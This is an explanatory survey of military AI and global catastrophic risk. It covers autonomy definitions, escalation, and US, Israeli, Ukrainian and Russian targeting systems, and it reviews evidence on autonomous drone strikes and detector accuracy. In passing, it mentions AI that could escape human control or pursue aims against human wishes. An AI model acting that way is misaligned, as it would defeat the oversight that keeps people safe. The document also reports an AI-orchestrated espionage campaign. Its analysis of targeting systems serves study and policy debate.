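# Military AI and catastrophic risk: autonomy, escalation and accountability

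## What is military AI, and why do existential-risk researchers study it?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in a photograph, planning a supply route or deciding which incoming missile to shoot at first. Some of this automation is old. Navies fired torpedoes that steered by sound in the Second World War, and the US military scheduled its transport in the 1991 Gulf War with the planning program DART. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) repeats, with some caution, the claim by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, that DART alone had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. The chapter, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also reports that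 most military AI was still mundane in 2023, when armed forces wanted it mainly for logistics, training and maintenance.

Five kinds of military AI matter for catastrophic risk. The first, *target recognition*, finds objects of military interest in images, radar or sound. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, applied it to drone video. The second, a *decision-support system*, analyses data and proposes targets or plans, while a person makes the formal decision. According to a +972 Magazine report from April 2024, Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom officers could then choose to attack. The third, an *autonomous weapon*, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. A warship's close-in gun does this when it shoots down a missile in the last seconds of flight.

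AI also serves *cyber operations*, meaning attacks on computer networks and the defence of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, as the first reported to have been orchestrated by AI. The spies used Anthropic's language model, Claude. A language model is an AI system trained on text, and it can answer questions, plan and, when connected to tools, act. A Bloomberg column of March 2026 said Claude also played a part in US strikes on Iran, under a headline asking how exactly it had helped. The same commercial product can evidently be used in several of the five kinds.

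*Warning and command systems* detect attacks and transmit orders. Those with the highest stakes are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of attack and order, carry out or prevent a nuclear launch. In 1983 the Soviet satellite network Oko mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Oko was an automated system, not AI in the modern sense, but states could now use AI to do its job.

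### The kill chain and the human's place in it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, fix, track, choose, strike, assess. For example, a drone's camera finds an object in a field. Analysts fix it by establishing that it is a truck-mounted missile launcher and where it stands, and sensors track it when it drives off. A commander chooses whether to attack, with which weapon, and how much danger to people nearby to accept. A crew strikes, and someone uses new images to assess whether the launcher still works. Target-recognition systems carry out the early steps, decision-support systems assist up to and including the choice, and an autonomous weapon makes the final selection and strikes. The Federation of American Scientists holds that AI is at present speeding up key stages of existing kill chains more than it is creating new categories of harm. A mistake at the "fix" step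 carries into every later step, and a faster chain leaves people less time to catch it.

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention. Sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will attack but cannot know exactly which one, when or where.

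This definition does not require AI. It covers landmines, whose target profile is simply weight. It does not cover decision-support systems, or a drone that navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts adopted similar wording by consensus, but added that the weapon must "identify" its target. This requirement arguably excludes a mine that explodes under any sufficient weight.

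People in the field describe the remaining human role in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, a person can interrupt an attack but does not need to approve it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons covers the second and third arrangements, as does the US Defense Department's policy, Directive 3000.09. According to the ICRC, in practice human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armed forces typically use the weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians.

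A person's place in the loop is a poor guide to how much they control. Operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so a human in the loop may approve everything. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, the standard that a person must have the time, information and authority to judge and stop a use of force. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an attack met this standard. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks.

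### Legality, dignity and scale

Most of the public argument about military AI is humanitarian. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. The ICRC argues that people must make these judgements and cannot hand them to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will hit, so they have to judge in advance whether each strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Lawyers and philosophers add that a machine may cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Another objection, based on human dignity, is that a machine should not decide whether a person dies, even if it would decide correctly.

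A single wrongful death is enough to raise all of these questions, but researchers who study existential risk start with how many people an event could kill and whether it would spread, so they worry about different systems. A ship's gun used far out at sea under a sailor's supervision would concern a humanitarian lawyer very little, but it could start a war if it shot down a rival's aircraft during a crisis. The difference is greater for decision-support systems. The ICRC's paper does not cover them, yet the Federation of American Scientists expects today's AI to disturb relations between rival powers mainly by affecting what leaders perceive and decide, and much less through weapons that act alone. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave most of that problem unaddressed.

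The two groups overlap. The ICRC also lists escalation among its concerns, and according to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain weapons that target people.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category, and researchers have not agreed on where it begins. Under an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, an event that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would qualify. One that killed 10,000 people might not, and the definition left the wide range in between undecided.

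The vagueness does no harm for most subjects, because the disasters that researchers imagine would kill hundreds of millions. But Maas and colleagues point out that some military AI scenarios would kill hundreds of thousands of people or a few million. They therefore set a threshold within the range, defining a global catastrophe as an event or series of directly connected events that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world.

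Any such threshold is contestable, as they acknowledge. Oddly, a war that killed two million people in a single country would not meet this one. The threshold is also very far from extinction, since one million people are about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Showing that military AI could cause a global catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that it could end humanity. That would require further steps, such as a nuclear war whose effects on climate and harvests outlast the fighting, or AI systems that escape human control.

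How seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI depends on what one expects AI to become. *Converging Risks* describes three camps. One thinks present AI is mostly hype. Another sees it as a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, whose dangers come from the people and institutions that use it. The third expects "autonomous power", AI capable enough to pursue its own aims against human wishes. Only the third camp needs a theory of what machines might want. An accidental war between nuclear powers is a real danger even if AI is a "normal" technology.

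### Stability and four routes of escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to start an arms race. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it has traditionally depended on credible deterrence, signals that the other side reads correctly, and enough time to deliberate. When stability fails, the result is escalation, an intended or unintended increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, calls a rise in intensity "vertical escalation" and a spread into new places, periods or domains "horizontal escalation".

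Escalation can take four routes. It is *intentional* when a government raises the stakes on purpose, to gain an advantage or show resolve. It is *inadvertent* when a government acts deliberately but fails to see that its rival will treat the act as crossing a line. The Federation gives the example of a conventional strike on a command post or sensor that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces. The attacker wants to win a local battle, but the enemy concludes that the attacker is trying to disarm it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, returned to Cold War thinking about this route to ask what AI would add to it.

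*Accidental* escalation starts with an event that no one in charge wanted, such as a malfunction, an unauthorised launch or a bomb on the wrong building. In *catalytic* escalation, a third party sets two rivals against each other, for instance with an attack that each blames on the other. Cyber operations are well suited to this because victims are slow to identify their attacker and states often work through proxies and contractors.

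A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, objects that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair warning against stories in which a glitch leads straight to war. But the commentary uses "inadvertent" more loosely than the definition above, and its objection applies mainly to the accidental route. On the inadvertent route, leaders authorise every step but misjudge how the other side will respond.

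### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To hold all this together, *Converging Risks* borrows a formula from US national security agencies:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors who could do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. The Federation treats it as the product of intent and capability. Vulnerability means the weaknesses a threat could exploit in machines, institutions or the people who run them. Consequence means the resulting harm, including harm caused by how others respond.

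Because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them reduces the total risk. Polio vaccination left the virus in existence but protected most of the people it could have infected. During the Cold War, hotlines between capitals reduced vulnerability by making misreading less likely, while limits on arsenals reduced the possible consequences. In the 1983 alarm, the threat was that two hostile states had missiles ready, the vulnerability was that a satellite system could mistake something harmless for an attack, and the consequence of an error was nuclear war. Petrov's scepticism reduced the vulnerability but left the other two factors unchanged.

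According to the Federation, AI could raise all three factors at once by giving attackers more capability, adding opaque parts to complicated systems and shortening the time for a response. If each factor rose by a quarter, the product would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). This calculation assumes that the factors move independently, but the Federation warns that they do not, because attackers adapt to defences and the consequences of one incident shape the intentions behind the next. It offers the formula only as a rule of thumb. The formula also fails for pure accidents, such as false alarms, because it defines threat as intent times capability and so gives a risk of zero when there is no intent. The model is useful for identifying places to intervene, but not for calculating the chance of an accidental war.

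### Who studies these risks

The organisations involved are few and varied. The Cambridge centre is academic. The Federation of American Scientists is much older, founded in 1945 by scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and funds research, including *Converging Risks*. It was still active on autonomous weapons in November 2026, when states meeting in Geneva extended their talks by two years. In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, complains that states settled for talk "for the 14th year".

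Other organisations approach the subject indirectly. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a guide to military AI for donors in 2022. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the May 2023 statement in which researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, wrote in 2025 about how AI could help a few people stage a coup. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm has commissioned surveys of catastrophic risks, including weapons of mass destruction.

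In 2023 Maas and colleagues found that existential-risk researchers, with a few exceptions, had paid "relatively little attention" to how military uses of AI could lead to a catastrophe. These researchers thought mostly about future systems as capable as people across many or all tasks, and imagined civilian laboratories building them. When they studied armed forces, it was usually for historical lessons, such as whether governments can keep dangerous science secret or make arms control last. The existing work on military AI itself dealt with autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach the threshold for catastrophe soon, and saw much more danger in nuclear weapons.

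The finding of "little attention" is now too strong. The Federation and the Future of Life Institute have since run workshops on AI in biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military integration, with over 300 participants in all, and many of the cases in the resulting report come from armed forces. "Relatively little" may still be right, given how much of the field's effort goes to superintelligence, but workshops and reports are only signs of interest and don't measure how the field divides its money or its researchers' time.

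## What do armed forces use AI for today?

In the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, Israel and the United States used decision-support systems at some stage in striking tens of thousands of targets. Weapons that select their own targets are much rarer in combat, apart from ships' defences against missiles, and little evidence supports the few claims that such a weapon has killed people.

### From sensor to damage report

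No armed force publishes its full targeting procedure. The example below traces a missile launcher parked at the edge of a town through a procedure that combines reported features of US and Israeli systems with ordinary military staff practice.

*Collection* begins when people decide which areas to watch. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts then gather images and signals, and software aboard aircraft may begin sorting them. According to military documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026, Israel's Hermes drones carry a system called Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies objects, filters the data sent to the ground, and passes a target to another drone when the first loses sight of it.

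*Fusion* puts separate streams of data on one map. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the US system Maven as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite images and intelligence on enemy troops. If a drone films a truck at the spot where a radio message originated, the software can link the two records, but analysts have to judge whether both concern the same vehicle.

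In *detection*, an algorithm trained on labelled images marks a shape as a probable launcher, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. In *ranking*, staff officers set priorities, perhaps launchers before warehouses, and the software uses them to order hundreds of candidates at once.

*Choice of weapon* means matching the target with an aircraft, a munition and a time. Newsmax describes a demonstration in which Maven compared the available forces and gave a commander several options. Fire Factory, an Israeli program, calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule. Planners can change the proposal, and Bloomberg reports that the program cut hours of work to minutes.

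For the *legal review*, software estimates the blast and the number of people nearby. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian about an algorithm that estimates how many civilians remain in a building and shows the result as green, yellow or red. A legal adviser considers whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A commander then gives or refuses *approval*. In the *strike*, a crew releases the weapon and its guidance system steers it to the target. For *damage assessment*, software compares images from before and after the strike, and analysts advise whether to attack again.

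People make decisions at nearly every step, but a later reviewer may not know about an earlier mistake. If the analyst accepted the label "launcher" for a lorry carrying pipes during detection, the lawyer may review a careful estimate of the civilians nearby without knowing that the target was misidentified.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven has expanded beyond its first task, searching drone video. Google, its original AI contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's Maven Smart System now supports most of the path above.

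The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. That is within the range of a CSIS estimate, quoted by Newsmax, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the attack twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*.

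AI's contribution to this is less certain. Cooper's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said only that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". The Defense Department and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Newsmax openly assumes that Maven played a central role. The most specific official statement came in court filings from June 2026, which quoted Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. He credited Maven with supporting the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Supporting" could mean anything from finding a target to scheduling an aircraft.

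The pace of the strikes does not show that AI found the targets. American planners had decades to list Iran's bases, and an air force can attack a fixed base from an old list. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports preliminary findings that the strike on a girls' school in Minab relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so at least some targets probably came from older databases.

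Claims about saved labour also need care. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that targeting information that once took 12 hours now arrives in under a minute. Money.bg presents the same staffing figures as if they came from the Iran campaign. Neither outlet explains whether the 20 soldiers did the same checks as the 2,000 people.

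Accounts of what the language model inside Maven does also differ. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together supplied target locations and ranked the targets by importance, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*. Republic World adds that Claude assessed the results of strikes. Newsmax describes a more modest role, letting people question Maven in ordinary language. The difference matters because a model that ranks targets affects who is attacked first, while one that only retrieves records leaves the ranking to other software and staff. Hawkins's remark fits both descriptions. The court filings also disclosed that a government version of xAI's Grok model ran inside Maven during the war, in a year when the department was in open dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use.

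### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known decision-support systems are the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known military ones, and recommends targets to an analyst. Lavender rates people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants.

Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said output rose to 100 a day once its new targeting division switched on the Gospel in the war of May 2021. Taken literally, that is more than 700 times the old rate. But by another count, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that 11-day war came from the Gospel, or some 18 a day. Kohavi may have meant a peak, or the output of the whole division, which employed hundreds of people. Even 18 a day would be over 100 times the old rate, but nobody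 has published a way to separate the software's contribution from the effects of added staff and the demands of war.

The increase in targets removed a practical limit on bombing. The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and again in 2021, but not in the war that began in October 2023. By mid-December, the military said it had struck more than 22,000. The Guardian, citing an official who had worked on earlier operations, reported that systems such as the Gospel let the army pursue a much larger pool of junior fighters, whose homes it had previously left alone. It is not known how many of the 22,000 targets came from the Gospel.

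The software also learned from lopsided data. A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that analysts had discarded records of things they examined and judged harmless. The Gospel therefore had examples of targets but none of non-targets, which is a poor basis for telling the two apart.

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call. They said that Lavender once listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the army approved it for wide use after a sample check found 90% of the entries correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target.

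The military rejects this account. It says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must verify every target independently. Both sides agree that the software exists and that analysts consulted it, but they disagree about whether its output amounted to a recommendation and whether anyone seriously checked it. The six testimonies are anonymous but consistent, so they carry some weight on the second question.

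### Weapons that finish the attack

Warships have carried autonomous weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines two radars with a rapid-firing gun. In automatic mode, its computer searches for objects, compares their speed and course with preset criteria, fires at those that match, and corrects its aim. The crew switches it on and can stop it. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used a Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds, too little time for a person to identify it, decide whether to fire, and aim.

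A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last years of the Cold War, homes in on radar transmissions and needs no human approval to attack. Many newer models, including Russia's Lancet, send video to an operator, who picks the target.

In Ukraine, jamming has led to more autonomy in small attack drones. A pilot normally steers by live video, but jammers and hills often break the radio link in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software guides the drone to it by tracking its image, even if the link fails. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because the pilot picks the target. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies use them, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

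Some newer Russian drones appear to select their own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, which has no parts for operator control but carries a computer that can run recognition software. Ukrainian analysts report that V2Us select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate in groups. Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths had been reported by August 2026.

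### Libya and the "Terminator" drones

The oldest of the much-cited claims concerns Libya in 2020. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons had attacked forces retreating from Tripoli. It named weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that could attack without a data link. The panel did not show that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in that mode or that it had killed anybody, but news outlets called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* notes that no death was ever confirmed.

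In a New Scientist article published on 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. By his account, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not stop them. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

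Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, so he should know what it was built to do, but he also has a product to promote. Watson's *Ukraine* reports that he was not present and that no recording exists. On a busy front, artillery or other drones could have killed the people whose bodies were found afterwards. The date is also unclear, because Glavcom places the trial during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but by mid-2024 Russia was the side attacking around Chasiv Yar.

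The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the trial and, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, probably never will. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so confirming the trial would be awkward. A Ukrainian major who had no part in the trial told New Scientist that his own unit always keeps an operator involved, but that isn't evidence of what another unit did. The trial is plausible, but the claim that it killed people depends on one man's second-hand account.

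### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In August the New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. The regional governor reported two dead and nine injured that day, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Later reports put the death toll at three: a 19-year-old student and two men.

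Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, nearly all of it from Ukrainian officials and experts. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found drones that had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation. The experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator sent the drone to the station and its software then looked for propane tanks. The drone did not reach the tanks; The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

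A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. Drones that landed without exploding are especially useful evidence, because an explosion can destroy an antenna. But a drone without a link did not necessarily choose its own target. Some cruise missiles also fly without further help to a point that a person programmed, comparing the ground with stored images to find their way. The Jetson, which Nvidia sells to students and start-ups, could be used for either target selection or this kind of navigation.

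The code is better evidence. If it contains a list of objects to find and turns a match into steering commands, the drone could select a target. To establish that it did so on 6 July, investigators would need a record from that flight of what the software detected and when the drone changed course. No published account mentions such a record. The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone in the fatal strike does not appear in their article. The place of impact does not show whether the software selected the target, because the drone missed and Russia was attacking petrol stations by every available means. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* cites a count of 66 such attacks in June, up from 15 in May.

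Whether the software selected the target also depends on what counts as the target. A person selected the petrol station, and the software chose where to hit it, so the software selected the target only if the target was a propane tank rather than the station. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, cited in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, says that the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage.

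Zaporizhzhia is still the best documented of the three cases because investigators could examine hardware and code. It very probably involved a drone that nobody could call back, carrying software able to pick an aim point. Nobody has proven whether that software had locked on to anything when three people died.

### China's programmes

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its military AI comes from doctrine, purchases and displays. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that war was evolving towards "intelligent" warfare, and its armed forces have made that a goal of their modernisation. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. They estimated that the armed forces were spending more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI, for uses including intelligence analysis,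 maintenance, target recognition and autonomous vehicles.

Armed forces have since begun to adopt language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned models from the company DeepSeek, and that researchers in Xi'an claimed to have used one to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Because procurement notices only list what an army wants and a university may hope to sell its work, neither is good evidence that the software works under jamming or that commanders trust it.

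### What armies gain

Speed is the main reason armed forces use AI. A mobile launcher may move before a slow staff can approve a strike on it, and a ship's crew cannot react fast enough to shoot down a missile by hand. Autonomy also makes jamming less useful, because the drone doesn't depend on a radio link. It can also reduce the risk to soldiers, since a crew that does not have to fly its drone all the way to the target can leave its position sooner and gives off fewer radio signals for the enemy to locate.

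AI clearly benefits ship defence, but published measurements of its benefits elsewhere are scarce and mostly count activity. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a blogger's summary of New York Times reporting, credits AI-driven systems with destroying dozens of Russian drones. Neither the summary nor the "Terminator" trial compares the success rate of AI systems with that of human pilots. Anthony King of the University of Exeter argues that human control is still more effective in the present war. He may be right, but Kokhanovskyy blames the government's ban for the limited use of his drones.

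More strikes do not necessarily bring victory, so the number of targets hit is a poor measure of a war's outcome. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to most tankers. This does not show that Maven failed at its task, which was to help find and strike targets.

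There is also little evidence for the promised gains in precision. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that Maven's algorithms, which US forces introduced in Somalia in December 2017, had reduced civilian harm there. Harm rose, but the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software contributed.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven spotted a vehicle that American observers had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, who lost an arm, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

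## How does an autonomous weapon select a target, and how reliably?

Older autonomous weapons have an easy recognition task. The Phalanx gun can identify a missile by its speed and course, because few harmless objects fly at a warship that way. A drone that targets trucks has a harder task, because trucks vary, civilians also drive them, and the same truck looks different from different angles.

### From image to impact

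A camera sends the drone's computer a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each point. An *object detector* turns the grid into a list of boxes, each drawn around something it has recognised. To build a detector for tanks, engineers collect pictures in which people have marked the tanks. A training procedure then adjusts the detector until its boxes match the marked ones, without engineers writing rules for what a tank looks like.

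The software gives each box a label and a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.83". The score reflects how closely the image fits the patterns from training. It is a poor guide to the probability that the label is correct, since far fewer than 83% of boxes scored 0.83 may contain trucks, especially in places unlike those in the training pictures. The *threshold*, which people set in advance, is the score a box must reach before the software treats it as a target.

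*Tracking* links the boxes in successive images so that the software keeps following the same truck as it moves. *Final guidance* converts the truck's position in the image into steering. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a $50 to $100 module that does both steps. One algorithm follows the truck that the pilot has marked, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says that such software matches images and moves control surfaces without understanding the situation as an operator does.

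With that module, a pilot spots an object and decides whether it counts as a target. In an autonomous weapon, software does both, using a detector and a threshold, though sometimes within narrow limits. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of an anti-ship missile that picks one vessel out of a group after people have chosen where and when to send it. Other weapons search more widely, so they pass more things that are not targets. An analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says Ukraine can launch Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and leave AI to direct them onto Russian equipment.

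### Why most flagged vehicles can be civilian

Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military and 990 are civilian. A detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. On average, it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, so about two in three flagged vehicles are civilian. The detector is good by ordinary standards, but most of its flags are wrong because civilian vehicles are 99 times as common as military ones.

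*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. If π is the share of real targets among everything the detector examines, s the share of targets it flags, and q the share of non-targets it flags, then

share of flags that are real targets = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

If 1% of vehicles are military (π = 0.01), and the detector flags 95% of those (s = 0.95) and 2% of civilian vehicles (q = 0.02), the probability that a flagged vehicle is military is 0.0095 / 0.0293, or about 32%. On a stretch of front where half the vehicles are military, the same detector would give a probability of about 98%. A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians it would endanger, unless one also knows where it will operate.

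With a lower threshold, the weapon misses fewer targets but makes more false identifications, and a higher threshold does the reverse. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles misidentified | Flagged: military | Flagged: civilian | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
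| High | 80% | 0.2% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 99.0 | 91% |

With the low threshold, the weapon finds two more military vehicles than with the high one but puts 97 more civilian vehicles at risk. No setting removes the trade-off between missing military vehicles and misidentifying civilian ones, and a commander who expects refugees on the road will want a higher threshold than one who fears a missile launcher. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says reliable software should also tell its user when a result is doubtful. A drone without a radio link cannot alert anyone, so its designers must decide beforehand what it does with a doubtful match.

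Published error rates often omit information needed for this calculation. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a false-positive rate of 1.6%. This could mean that 1.6% of its alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm. In the second case, operators could face a stream of false warnings, because cars and birds make far more noises than missiles do.

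Equipment is also easier to recognise than people are. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that designers of weapons against equipment can often rely on very distinct markers of one type of platform, and that some of those platforms, such as incoming missiles, have nobody aboard. By contrast, a fighter may wear the same clothes as a farmer, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets but still wear the same uniform.

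### What tests have measured

Researchers usually score detectors by *average precision*, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the box counts as correct only if it overlaps the object's true outline closely enough. The score combines results across all confidence thresholds. It rises when the detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it raises more false alarms, so a score of 30 does not mean that the detector found 30% of the targets.

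Free target-detection software performed poorly in a recent European trial. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best detector scored 29.3 when the boxes it drew around targets had to overlap the correct boxes by at least half. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter measure of overlap.

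These figures probably understate what an army could achieve. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and some scored lower because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. But the trial was also easier than selecting targets in combat, because it put tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle". Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential.

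Camouflage is hard even for detectors with that training. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, and foliage lowered the score most. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were usually easy to see, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included Russia's T-90 tank and Germany's Leopard 2, and confusing those two in a war could mean attacking one's own side.

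Adding artificial pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score to 69.9, which recovered a little under half of the loss. Stein and colleagues tested one detector on 303 camouflaged pictures, so the exact numbers may differ for other systems. Still, the result suggests that engineers can partly fix a weakness once they know about it.

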